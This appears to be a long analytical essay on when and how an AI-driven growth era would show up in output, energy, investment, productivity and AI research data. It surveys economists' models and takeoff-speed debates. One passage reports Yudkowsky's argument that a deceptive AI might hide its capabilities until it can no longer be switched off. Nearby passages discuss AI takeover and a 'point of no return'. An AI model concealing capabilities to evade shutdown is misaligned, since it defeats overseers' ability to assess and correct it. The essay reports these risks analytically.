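Their full model adds a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research, and research produces better machines, which automate more tasks. In the first of two versions, they assume that machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, which is their estimate for American business since 1950. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. The doubling time of income per person falls from 35 years to 28, which is too small a change to mark a new era.

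In the second version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks can never be automated. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

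A simplified equation for this second version has the same form as Roodman's, with an exponent of 1.06, which makes its curve almost the same as the hyperbola Kremer fitted to a million years of population. The equation, which leaves out weak links, reaches infinity in 23 years, and including them delays the explosion to about 40 years.

The numbers are far from settled. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found income 19 per cent above trend in 2060; in the March draft, the figure is 13 per cent. They also asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks American industries had automated at each date, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between machines and workers in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The elasticity requires an even larger extrapolation, because the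 studies behind it observed ordinary changes in prices and wages, not infinite productivity.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously they take weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. By contrast, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with the 13 per cent it quotes for their fastest scenario.

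Weak links and new goods are separate reasons for slow growth. Weak links hold output back only as long as people still have to do some of the work. New goods could hold measured growth back even after machines did all the work. Jones and Tonetti leave out new goods by assuming a fixed list of tasks.

### The case for explosive growth

If robots could do every task, including building more robots, output should grow very fast. Suppose each robot can produce *A* new robots a year if it does nothing else. If society reinvests a fraction *s* of output, the number of robots and output both grow at a rate of *sA*. With *A* equal to 1 and a fifth of output reinvested, growth is 20 per cent a year without any new inventions. Inventions would raise *A*, so growth would speed up.

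Trammell uses biology to suggest how high *A* could go. An octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and robots could use long, specialised supply chains, whereas each octopus egg has to build an octopus by itself. Reinvesting a fifth of output at that rate would give growth more than a million times as fast as today's. The comparison is generous because it counts eggs, and in a stable population only about two of a female's offspring survive to breed. Robots would also run short of materials. But even growth thousands of times slower would be far faster than any in history.

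A second argument is that machines working a hundred times as fast as people could get through the next thousand years of discoveries in ten. Trammell finds both arguments powerful but sees gaps in each. Some research has to happen in sequence, and machines might change which goods people consume as well as how fast they make them.

Readers of his 2025 post challenged him on that last point. One commenter argued that the slowdown in his example comes from the shape of people's preferences and has little to do with automation. If AI speeds up all production by the same factor, the economy moves faster along its existing path, and past growth remains a reasonable guide. The commenter also struggled to think of a product that people could never make without full automation. And if even some people want things without limit, such as enormous computers or other galaxies, their spending should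 keep output growing rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

Trammell replied that the technology that automates production will probably also change which goods get invented, so faster growth and a shift in spending could well arrive together. At 30 per cent a year, the economy would soon be a thousand times larger, and nobody knows what people that rich would want. He admitted he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the whole effect of automation. The commenter seems right that the example shows only what is possible. The point about unlimited wants is also a good reply, though it works only if people with such wants account for a substantial share of total spending.

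Trammell has since put rough odds on the outcome. He gives a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, parts of government and the human touch. In the other two-thirds of cases, his middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times today's, which leaves a 1 in 4 chance of less than ten times. Together,

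1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

So he thinks it about as likely as not that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. He presents these odds as guesses. They are less sceptical than they sound, because growth at ten times today's rate, about 30 per cent a year, would double output every 2.6 years. If it lasted, that would be a new growth mode by any dating rule. He gives no separate odds for growth that hardly changes.

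### Dating an era by world output

Growth in world output of 30 per cent a year for a decade would therefore be very hard to explain without a new era, but steady growth of 3 per cent a year would not show that the old era was continuing.

The crossover rule is especially likely to fail. The power *a* in Hanson's CES formula equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. In all his fits *a* is positive, so the new part of the economy gains weight as it grows. With an elasticity of 0.3, *a* is about −2.3, and the new part loses weight as it grows. Machine production could then grow a millionfold without ever crossing over, because people would spend a shrinking share of their income on it.

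Thresholds and break tests have a milder version of the problem. They would detect a new era only if spending moved to new or scarce goods slowly enough for growth to rise and stay high. In Trammell's automation example, a threshold of 10 per cent a year would date the start of the era correctly, but it would place the end fourteen years after the start, just as production of the first good began to double every year.

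This weakness would have mattered much less in earlier eras. As long as most output was food and other necessities for a growing population, more output meant more of the same things, and no large share of spending could move elsewhere. World output would be a good guide to the start of farming if we had reliable figures for it. The figures for an AI-driven era would be far better, but steady growth in total output could hide very rapid growth in the output of individual goods.

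## Which quantity should an AI-driven era change first?

Even if AI eventually makes world output grow much faster, and new goods and weak links don't hold measured output back, output could still be one of the last series to change. Most people who have argued about this wanted to know how much warning the world would get, but their arguments also imply an order in which the series should speed up.

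### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano proposed a test based on output alone in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, so a slow takeoff would include years of growth at about six times the present rate.

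*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate between Christiano and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff. Christiano mainly argues that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could usually have built a slightly worse but still very useful one a little earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, applied the same four-to-one ratio to past world output and found only two periods when growth appeared to speed up more sharply than that. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and growth probably exceeded the ratio between 10,000 and 4000 BC as well. The industrial revolution was slow by this test. Both exceptions come from De Long's early figures, which are based on population, so they are weak evidence that output can jump. In Deevey's population figures, growth slowed after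 4000 BC, so the exception between 4000 and 3000 BC, the better documented of the two, would disappear.

A takeoff can also fail Christiano's test when AI improves at a steady pace, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. A reply there, evidently from Christiano, finds the dividing line with a simple model in which machines can replace people perfectly, so total output is AI output plus human output. The next table applies that model, assuming human output grows by 3 per cent a year, and shows how fast total output grows in the years before it first doubles in a single year.

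| AI output multiplies each year by | Four years before | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Doubling year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% | Slow |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 100% | Fast |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 100% | Fast |

The dividing line between slow and fast is about 3.2-fold growth a year. In the last row, world output would look almost normal until a year before it doubled. AI output grows at a constant rate in every row, so a series for AI output alone would show no acceleration, just as coal production showed none in England.

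Christiano originally gave a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff by this definition, and the reply raises that to 40 or 50 per cent. According to the reply, takeoff will probably be slower than the simple model implies because people and machines will still depend on each other and new chips take time to build, though AI that works mainly on improving AI could speed it up. The reply's biggest uncertainty is how much revenue AI will earn before it transforms the economy. A slow takeoff would be very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but if it were only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how investors value AI companies.

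### Could the decisive events come before output moves?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo objects to using output at all. He argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities and would arrive only after people had applied those capabilities across the economy. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

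He wants to date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still advise a political faction. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. Or AI might need years to transform industry because firms have to design products and build factories, while a political takeover needs much less.

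His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. Growth in world output picked up only around 1850, and he argues that by then it had long been clear which part of the world would dominate.

A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by 0.14 per cent a year. At that rate, world population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, whereas common estimates suggest something like 50-fold. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. By the end of the exchange, he thought the industrial revolution was weaker evidence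 than he had supposed for a gap between output and decisive events.

He may have conceded too much. British output had been growing by about 0.6 per cent a year since the late fifteenth century, so a series for the leading country would have given much earlier warning than the world total. But Cortés conquered Mexico for Spain between 1519 and 1521, some sixty years before the earliest break anyone has found in English income, and Spain's own growth later gave way to decline. So a country can gain enormous power without any lasting change in its growth.

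Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government trains an AI that is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the test counts the takeoff as slow. In another, firms invent profitable robots and self-driving cars years before they deploy enough of them to affect world output, so everyone has plenty of warning. Much more powerful AI then arrives, and growth goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without stopping at 30. The test would count this takeoff as fast despite the warning.

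Kokotajlo also answers three objections:

- Output is at least easy to measure. He would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one.
- Profitable uses of AI should still come before the point of no return. He accepts that this has some force, and suggests the market value of leading AI projects as a better measure than output.
- There are many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so output should accelerate first. He replies that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 per cent of all human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to cause at least one catastrophe.

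The last reply fits the weak-links model, in which automating even a large part of the economy may raise output only modestly.

Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why output might not change in time to give warning. Regulators can delay useful products such as self-driving cars, but a disaster doesn't need their approval. A deceptive AI might hide its capabilities until it no longer risks being switched off. In both cases output would be falsely reassuring, though the number of chips or the amount of electricity used might not be.

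### How late was output in earlier transitions?

The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories worked. A steam engine drove a single long shaft, and belts carried power from it to every machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings. Owners often delayed this change until their old factories wore out.

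Computers took about as long. Firms began to buy them in the early 1950s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, and the improvement lasted about a decade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected computing to raise growth much more. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes him calling the weak productivity figures one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade.

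In both cases, about four decades passed between the first commercial use and a clear rise in productivity growth. Neither technology started a new growth mode, so these delays don't show how long a new mode would take to arrive.

AI might spread faster. A firm can start using a new model the day it comes out, and capable AI could help the firm reorganize around it. But Fortune (2026) reported that many businesses still used AI minimally, while Brynjolfsson had found a small group automating whole streams of work and finishing tasks in hours instead of weeks.

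A short lag could also matter more than the long lags of the past did. If AI capacity doubles every nine months, it grows about 100-fold in five years. By the time output reflected one generation of AI, several far more capable generations would already exist.

### Nordhaus's early signs

Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear in the economic accounts before growth explodes. In his model, people produce output with labour and with capital that keeps getting more efficient. They reinvest a fixed fraction of output in more capital. If the amount of labour is constant,

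growth of output = capital's share × (growth of its efficiency + growth of its quantity),

where capital's share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. If capital can replace labour easily, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, its share rises towards 100 per cent as it becomes more efficient. The economy then consists almost entirely of capital producing more capital, and growth keeps accelerating even though efficiency improves at a steady rate.

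In his simulation, efficiency rises by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Output growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80, because even a tiny share of such a large economy is a lot. Labour's falling share of income would therefore be a better early sign than falling wages.

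Nordhaus turned the model into six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015, and his results are now more than a decade old.

| Sign that growth is about to explode | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
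| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It had, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Weakly positive |
| Industries outside computing show large unmeasured gains | No broad sign of them | Negative |

He then projected the two positive trends forward. Capital's share would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. He concluded that an explosion was not near. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, also treated the elasticity as evidence against the model, but asked for a simple model of explosive growth that fitted the data better.

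The date of 2100 depends heavily on how fast capital improves. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Raising capital's share from 40 per cent, about its 2015 level, to 80 per cent multiplies that ratio by six, which requires 6^5, or about 7,800, times as much effective capital per worker. This would take 94 years at growth of 10 per cent a year, but 13 if effective capital doubled every year.

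The equation also shows that the shares give early warning only if efficiency improves steadily. If capital suddenly began to improve much faster, output growth would rise immediately, in proportion to capital's current share, but that share would take years to rise. If only a small part of capital, such as AI chips, improves faster, output growth barely changes at first, and the shares are again the better guide.

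Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computing. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement errors, and calls for more research before linking the rise to computing.

The capital-output ratio is even harder to interpret. It may rise early in an explosion, because people build a great deal of equipment before it is good enough to do most of the work. Later, the ratio falls as each machine produces more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) therefore leaves this test out of its monthly tracker, but adds energy use and real interest rates. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save and borrowers have to offer them more.

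Interest rates and investment could therefore rise before AI has raised anyone's income. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment projected up to 2027 makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The 2.7-fold figure reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Building data centres also counts as output, so GDP may rise because firms are preparing for AI rather than because AI is doing useful work.

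### If software improves first

Researchers who expect AI to improve itself disagree about whether the feedback would start in software or in industry. In the software version, AI systems develop better AI algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and these make further improvements. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this loop sustains itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that the improvement exceeds this threshold, though it could fall short.

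We can write the condition as a growth equation. Suppose each doubling of all research done so far improves algorithms by *r* doublings, and research proceeds in proportion to the quality *A* of the algorithms. Then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

This has the same form as Roodman's equation for world output. If *r* is 1, quality grows at a steady rate. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before, and if *r* is 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer. Whatever *r* is, other limits, such as the number of chips available for experiments, would eventually slow the loop.

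In this version, the number of chips doesn't have to change, so the new era could begin without a rise in operations per second or energy use. A better measure is "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. Open Philanthropy uses this measure in its work on takeoff speeds, and dates the takeoff by tasks rather than output. By its definition, the takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them.

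Output would respond only when AI companies sold better services or used the research to improve other industries. If the companies kept their best systems for their own research, as in Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, the national accounts might show little more than rising investment.

### If machines build more machines

In the 2025 Forethought essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the rival path, a feedback loop in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three phases in a Forethought conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?* AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, and discuss doubling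 times as short as a week.

A less extreme estimate starts from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A researcher can use them to calculate how fast industry could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* estimates roughly one doubling a year, even with heavy regulation. In the simple model above, AI output that only doubles each year produces a slow takeoff, because total growth rises gradually towards 100 per cent a year and passes through a four-year doubling on the way.

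On this path, the number of robots would be an early sign. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. Across all kinds of robot, the average doubling time was about three years. Humanoid production would have to grow about 5,000-fold before a year's output equalled 1 per cent of the world's population. That would take six years at the recent pace, but the supply of precision gears currently limits production to about 30 times its present level, or five doublings.

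Rising energy use would be the other sign. Robots and factories need power to run, and making steel or cement takes a lot of heat. Computing can save energy in ways that heavy industry can't. Nordhaus calculates that a desktop computer uses about one ten-trillionth as much power per operation as ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. If physical industry doubled every year, no plausible gain in efficiency could keep its energy use from rising sharply.

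### An order for the five series

The order below is an inference from these arguments. It refers to energy and output per person in the leading country, and to output and population worldwide.

| Order | If software improves first | If industry expands first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, provided it includes better software | Information processing |
| 2 | Output per person | Energy capture |
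| 3 | World output | Output per person |
| 4 | Energy capture | World output |
| 5 | Population, perhaps never | Population, perhaps never |

Information processing should change first on both paths, because robots can't run factories without capable AI. But it has grown quickly for eighty years without starting a new era in any other series, so it is the most likely to give a false alarm. A further rise in computing would be much stronger evidence of a new era if energy or output per person then changed.

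Output growth should speed up in the leading country before it does in the world as a whole. If a country with 1 per cent of world output began to double its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, world growth would be only 4 per cent in the first year and about 10 per cent in the fourth.

Energy's place on the software path is the least certain. In practice, companies are adding chips as well as improving algorithms. Based on the H100 power figures given earlier, the world's AI chips and their data centres drew at most about 28 billion watts in March 2026, or 0.8 per cent of average electricity generation. A few more doublings without better efficiency would visibly raise electricity use, possibly before AI had much effect on income. On the industrial path, energy and output would rise at nearly the same time, since new machines count as output when firms build them. Energy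 goes first in the table mainly because falling prices can't reduce its weight.

Population should change last, because births add people slowly and machines can take the place of additional workers. In earlier eras, a larger workforce required more people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes AI as a potential "accumulable substitute" for labour, meaning that society can use some of what it produces to build more AI. Greater wealth is also unlikely to bring back large families, since families have become smaller as incomes rose. Curing every disease would also do little to speed up population growth. About 130 million children are born each year, equal to 1.6 per cent of the world's population, so even if nobody died, population would grow more slowly than it did in the late 1960s.

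AI could reduce the population. Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone, which would end the population series rather than begin a growth mode. The series could also rise if we counted machines as people. One commenter on *Failed Singularity Model* imagines emulated human brains that multiply until income per head falls back to subsistence. Population would then grow explosively, and the Malthusian regime would return. If we count only humans, an AI-driven era could begin without any acceleration in population growth.

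## Is any of these quantities already growing at a new rate?

World output is not growing at a new rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). At those rates output doubles every 20 to 23 years, slightly more slowly than it did between 2000 and 2019.

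The 2026 figure is hard to interpret because a war in the Middle East has raised oil prices. An IMF official told Reuters that growth would have dropped to 2.5 per cent if countries hadn't drawn on reserves and found other suppliers. AI investment raised growth, so without the oil shock growth might have accelerated slightly.

The parts of the economy that build and run AI are growing much faster than the economy as a whole. In the next table, the electricity and investment figures come mainly from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The revenue data for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The shares of world output assume a total of about $120 trillion at current prices.

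| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of the relevant total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output, 2026 forecast | 3.1% | 23 years | All |
| World energy use, 2025 | 1.3% | 54 years | All |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years | All |
| Electricity for data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years | 1.7% of electricity |
| Electricity for AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years | Part of the 1.7% |
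| Investment by five technology firms, 2026 forecast | 75% | 15 months | 0.6% of output |
| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2026 | 13-fold | 3 months | 0.04% of output |

Everything in the table that doubles in less than five years is still under 2 per cent of its total.

### Electricity

According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, and their use had grown by 12 per cent a year over the previous five years. In 2025 they used 485 terawatt-hours, 17 per cent more. Growth has therefore accelerated, cutting the doubling time from about six years to 4.4, though data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity.

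The growth in data centres' electricity use had little effect on total world demand. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) puts growth in world electricity demand at 3 per cent. The extra 70 terawatt-hours used by data centres accounted for about 0.25 percentage points of that, or a twelfth. China accounted for 58 per cent of the increase in world demand, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

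World electricity demand also grew more slowly than in 2024, when it rose by 4.4 per cent. Oil & Gas 360's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that total energy use grew by 1.3 per cent, just below the average for the previous decade. World population grows by about 0.9 per cent a year, so energy per person rose by only 0.4 per cent, a rate that would double it in about 170 years. The United States is the place to look for an early change, because data centres there already account for half of the growth in electricity demand.

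The IEA does not expect the pace of 2025 to last. It projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand, which implies growth of 14 per cent a year. It expects AI-focused sites to triple their use from 2025 to 2030, whereas their use would rise more than sevenfold if they kept growing by 50 per cent a year. The IEA is cautious because memory chips, grid connections and electrical equipment are in short supply.

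Electricity is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, 50 per cent more electricity would have been enough for at least 15 times as many. But people have moved towards video, long reasoning and tasks that AI agents do on their own, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

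Even a sizeable economic boost from AI might raise energy use only slightly. The IEA estimates that such a boost would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, adding at most about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in demand. It expects the economic gains to come mostly in knowledge-based services in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. This fits the path on which software improves first and energy use responds late.

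### Investment arrives before the results

Five large technology firms invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects their investment to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion. The increase of $300 billion equals about 0.25 per cent of world output, but it adds less than that to growth because some of the money replaces other investment and some goes on higher prices for scarce parts.

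According to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026), the IMF warned that money is flowing in before productivity has improved widely.

The spending raises output more in the countries that make the equipment than in those that buy it. The IMF forecasts growth of only 2.3 per cent for the United States in both 2026 and 2027, partly because it imports so much of the equipment for its AI investment. It forecasts 10.7 per cent for Taiwan, which is growing fast because the rest of the world is buying its chips. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under seven years, close to the final rate in Hanson's CES model, and a threshold of 10 per cent a year applied to Taiwan alone would date a new era to 2026. But most of that growth would stop if orders levelled off, even if every chip already sold kept running.

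The IMF's main forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF also modelled a more optimistic case, with more investment and earlier, larger productivity gains. In that case, world output in 2029 is 0.6 per cent higher than in the main forecast, according to 央广网's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). Spread over three years, that adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth and shortens the doubling time of output by about a year. The IMF's pessimistic case, in which American share prices fall by 20 per cent, lowers world output by more than the optimistic case raises it.

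### What a small, fast sector adds to growth

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI would transform the economy more than industrialization did, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026). Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. The 2025 figure comes from annual accounts, which auditors must check before a company can list its shares. Interim figures, like those for 2026, are normally unaudited, and Anthropic was still amending the prospectus on 17 November (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic, 2026).

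Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twice its quarterly average for the first half of the year, equivalent to doubling about every four months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss and that growth fell during the quarter, so the latest pace must be slower. Anthropic is also an outlier, since revenue at leading AI companies has typically grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

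Suppose, then, that a sector makes up 0.1 per cent of world output and triples every year. That is about $120 billion, or somewhat less than twice Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. In the first year the sector grows from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the original total, so it adds 0.2 points to growth. It adds about 0.6 points in the second year and 1.8 in the third. If everything else grows by 3 per cent a year, world growth goes from 3.2 per cent to 3.6 and then 4.7. (The last two are slightly below the simple sums because the rest of the economy has grown in the meantime.)

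The first year's contribution would be impossible to pick out, because world growth changed by twice as much between 2025 and 2026, in large part because of oil. By the third year the effect would be hard to miss, and in the fourth, growth would reach nearly 8 per cent. Normal growth today is therefore compatible with a new mode starting within a few years, but equally compatible with a sector that stalls at 1 per cent of output, as nearly all fast-growing activities have done.

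This calculation should use value added, however, not revenue. World output is the sum of value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms to produce it. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion for the nine months. If it bought all of that from other companies, its value added was at most 44 per cent of its revenue. The rest belongs to the firms that supplied the computing, and partly to their suppliers. Adding together the revenues of an AI developer, its cloud provider and the chipmaker could count the same computation three times.

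National accountants would restore part of the difference, because they treat software that a firm develops for its own use as investment. Some of the computing that went into new models therefore counts as output. When a law firm subscribes to Claude, the fee is also deducted as one of the firm's costs, so total output rises only if the firm produces more as a result, or if the AI company produces the service with fewer resources than the firm saved.

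But the correction changes the dates little. If value added is half of revenue, a sector that triples every year runs less than eight months behind the schedule above. Falling prices move the dates earlier. If revenue tripled while prices halved, the quantity sold would rise sixfold, and chain-weighted output would gain closer to 0.4 points than 0.2 in the first year.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over the nine months is irrelevant here because much of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which has nothing to do with production. Market value, which Kokotajlo proposed as a better early sign than output, has been erratic. Saini and Wang report that some unnamed investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

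### American productivity and labour's share

If AI were already making workers much more productive, it should appear first in American figures. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is just above the 3.5 per cent that Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik required of a growth acceleration, though they measured income per person and required faster growth to last eight years.

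A single quarter is too noisy to use. The same release raised the estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, so its doubling time has fallen from 47 years to 32. A break test might well find a break there. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and the improvement is no larger than an ordinary good spell, like that of the late 1990s, would produce. The improvement is also not visible in manufacturing, where productivity rose by only 0.3 per cent in the latest quarter.

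Surveys of firms suggest that AI has contributed little so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. A new growth mode would surely be large enough for managers to notice, even though they may miss small gains.

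Labour's share of income is closer to what Nordhaus predicted. It fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47 per cent is a rough measure of capital's share, since it includes profits, rent, interest and depreciation. Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising by nearly half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take more than 65 years to reach his threshold of 80 per cent.

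The record low in labour's share is weak evidence about AI. The share has been falling since long before chatbots, and expensive oil may have raised the profits of American energy producers in 2026. If AI were causing the fall, productivity growth should have sped up a lot, and so far it hasn't.

Nordhaus also tracked information capital as a share of all capital, and projected that it would take more than a century to reach his threshold. The investment boom suggests it will take less time. The world invests about $30 trillion a year, a quarter of its output, and five technology firms alone will account for about 2 per cent of that in 2026, up from a little over 1 per cent in 2025. Information capital's share of the capital stock will rise more slowly than these figures suggest, because some of the money pays for buildings and power supplies, and chips become obsolete within a few years.

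### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Output would respond late if AI first accelerated its own development. Cunningham, Trammell and seven other economists ask whether AI has begun to do this. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

They multiply three quantities:

- the response of algorithms to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
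- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate that algorithms twice as efficient add about 4.5 points.
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured properly.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which happens when each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points then roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling just as quickly.

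To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of that period, and use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about 50 per cent, and the loop slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips.

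They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the gain was twofold, each point was worth only a little over 4 per cent. Other choices would reverse the result. In one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four was worth about 19 per cent.

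Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak but seems to be strengthening, which is a fair reading of very uncertain numbers. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note there (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

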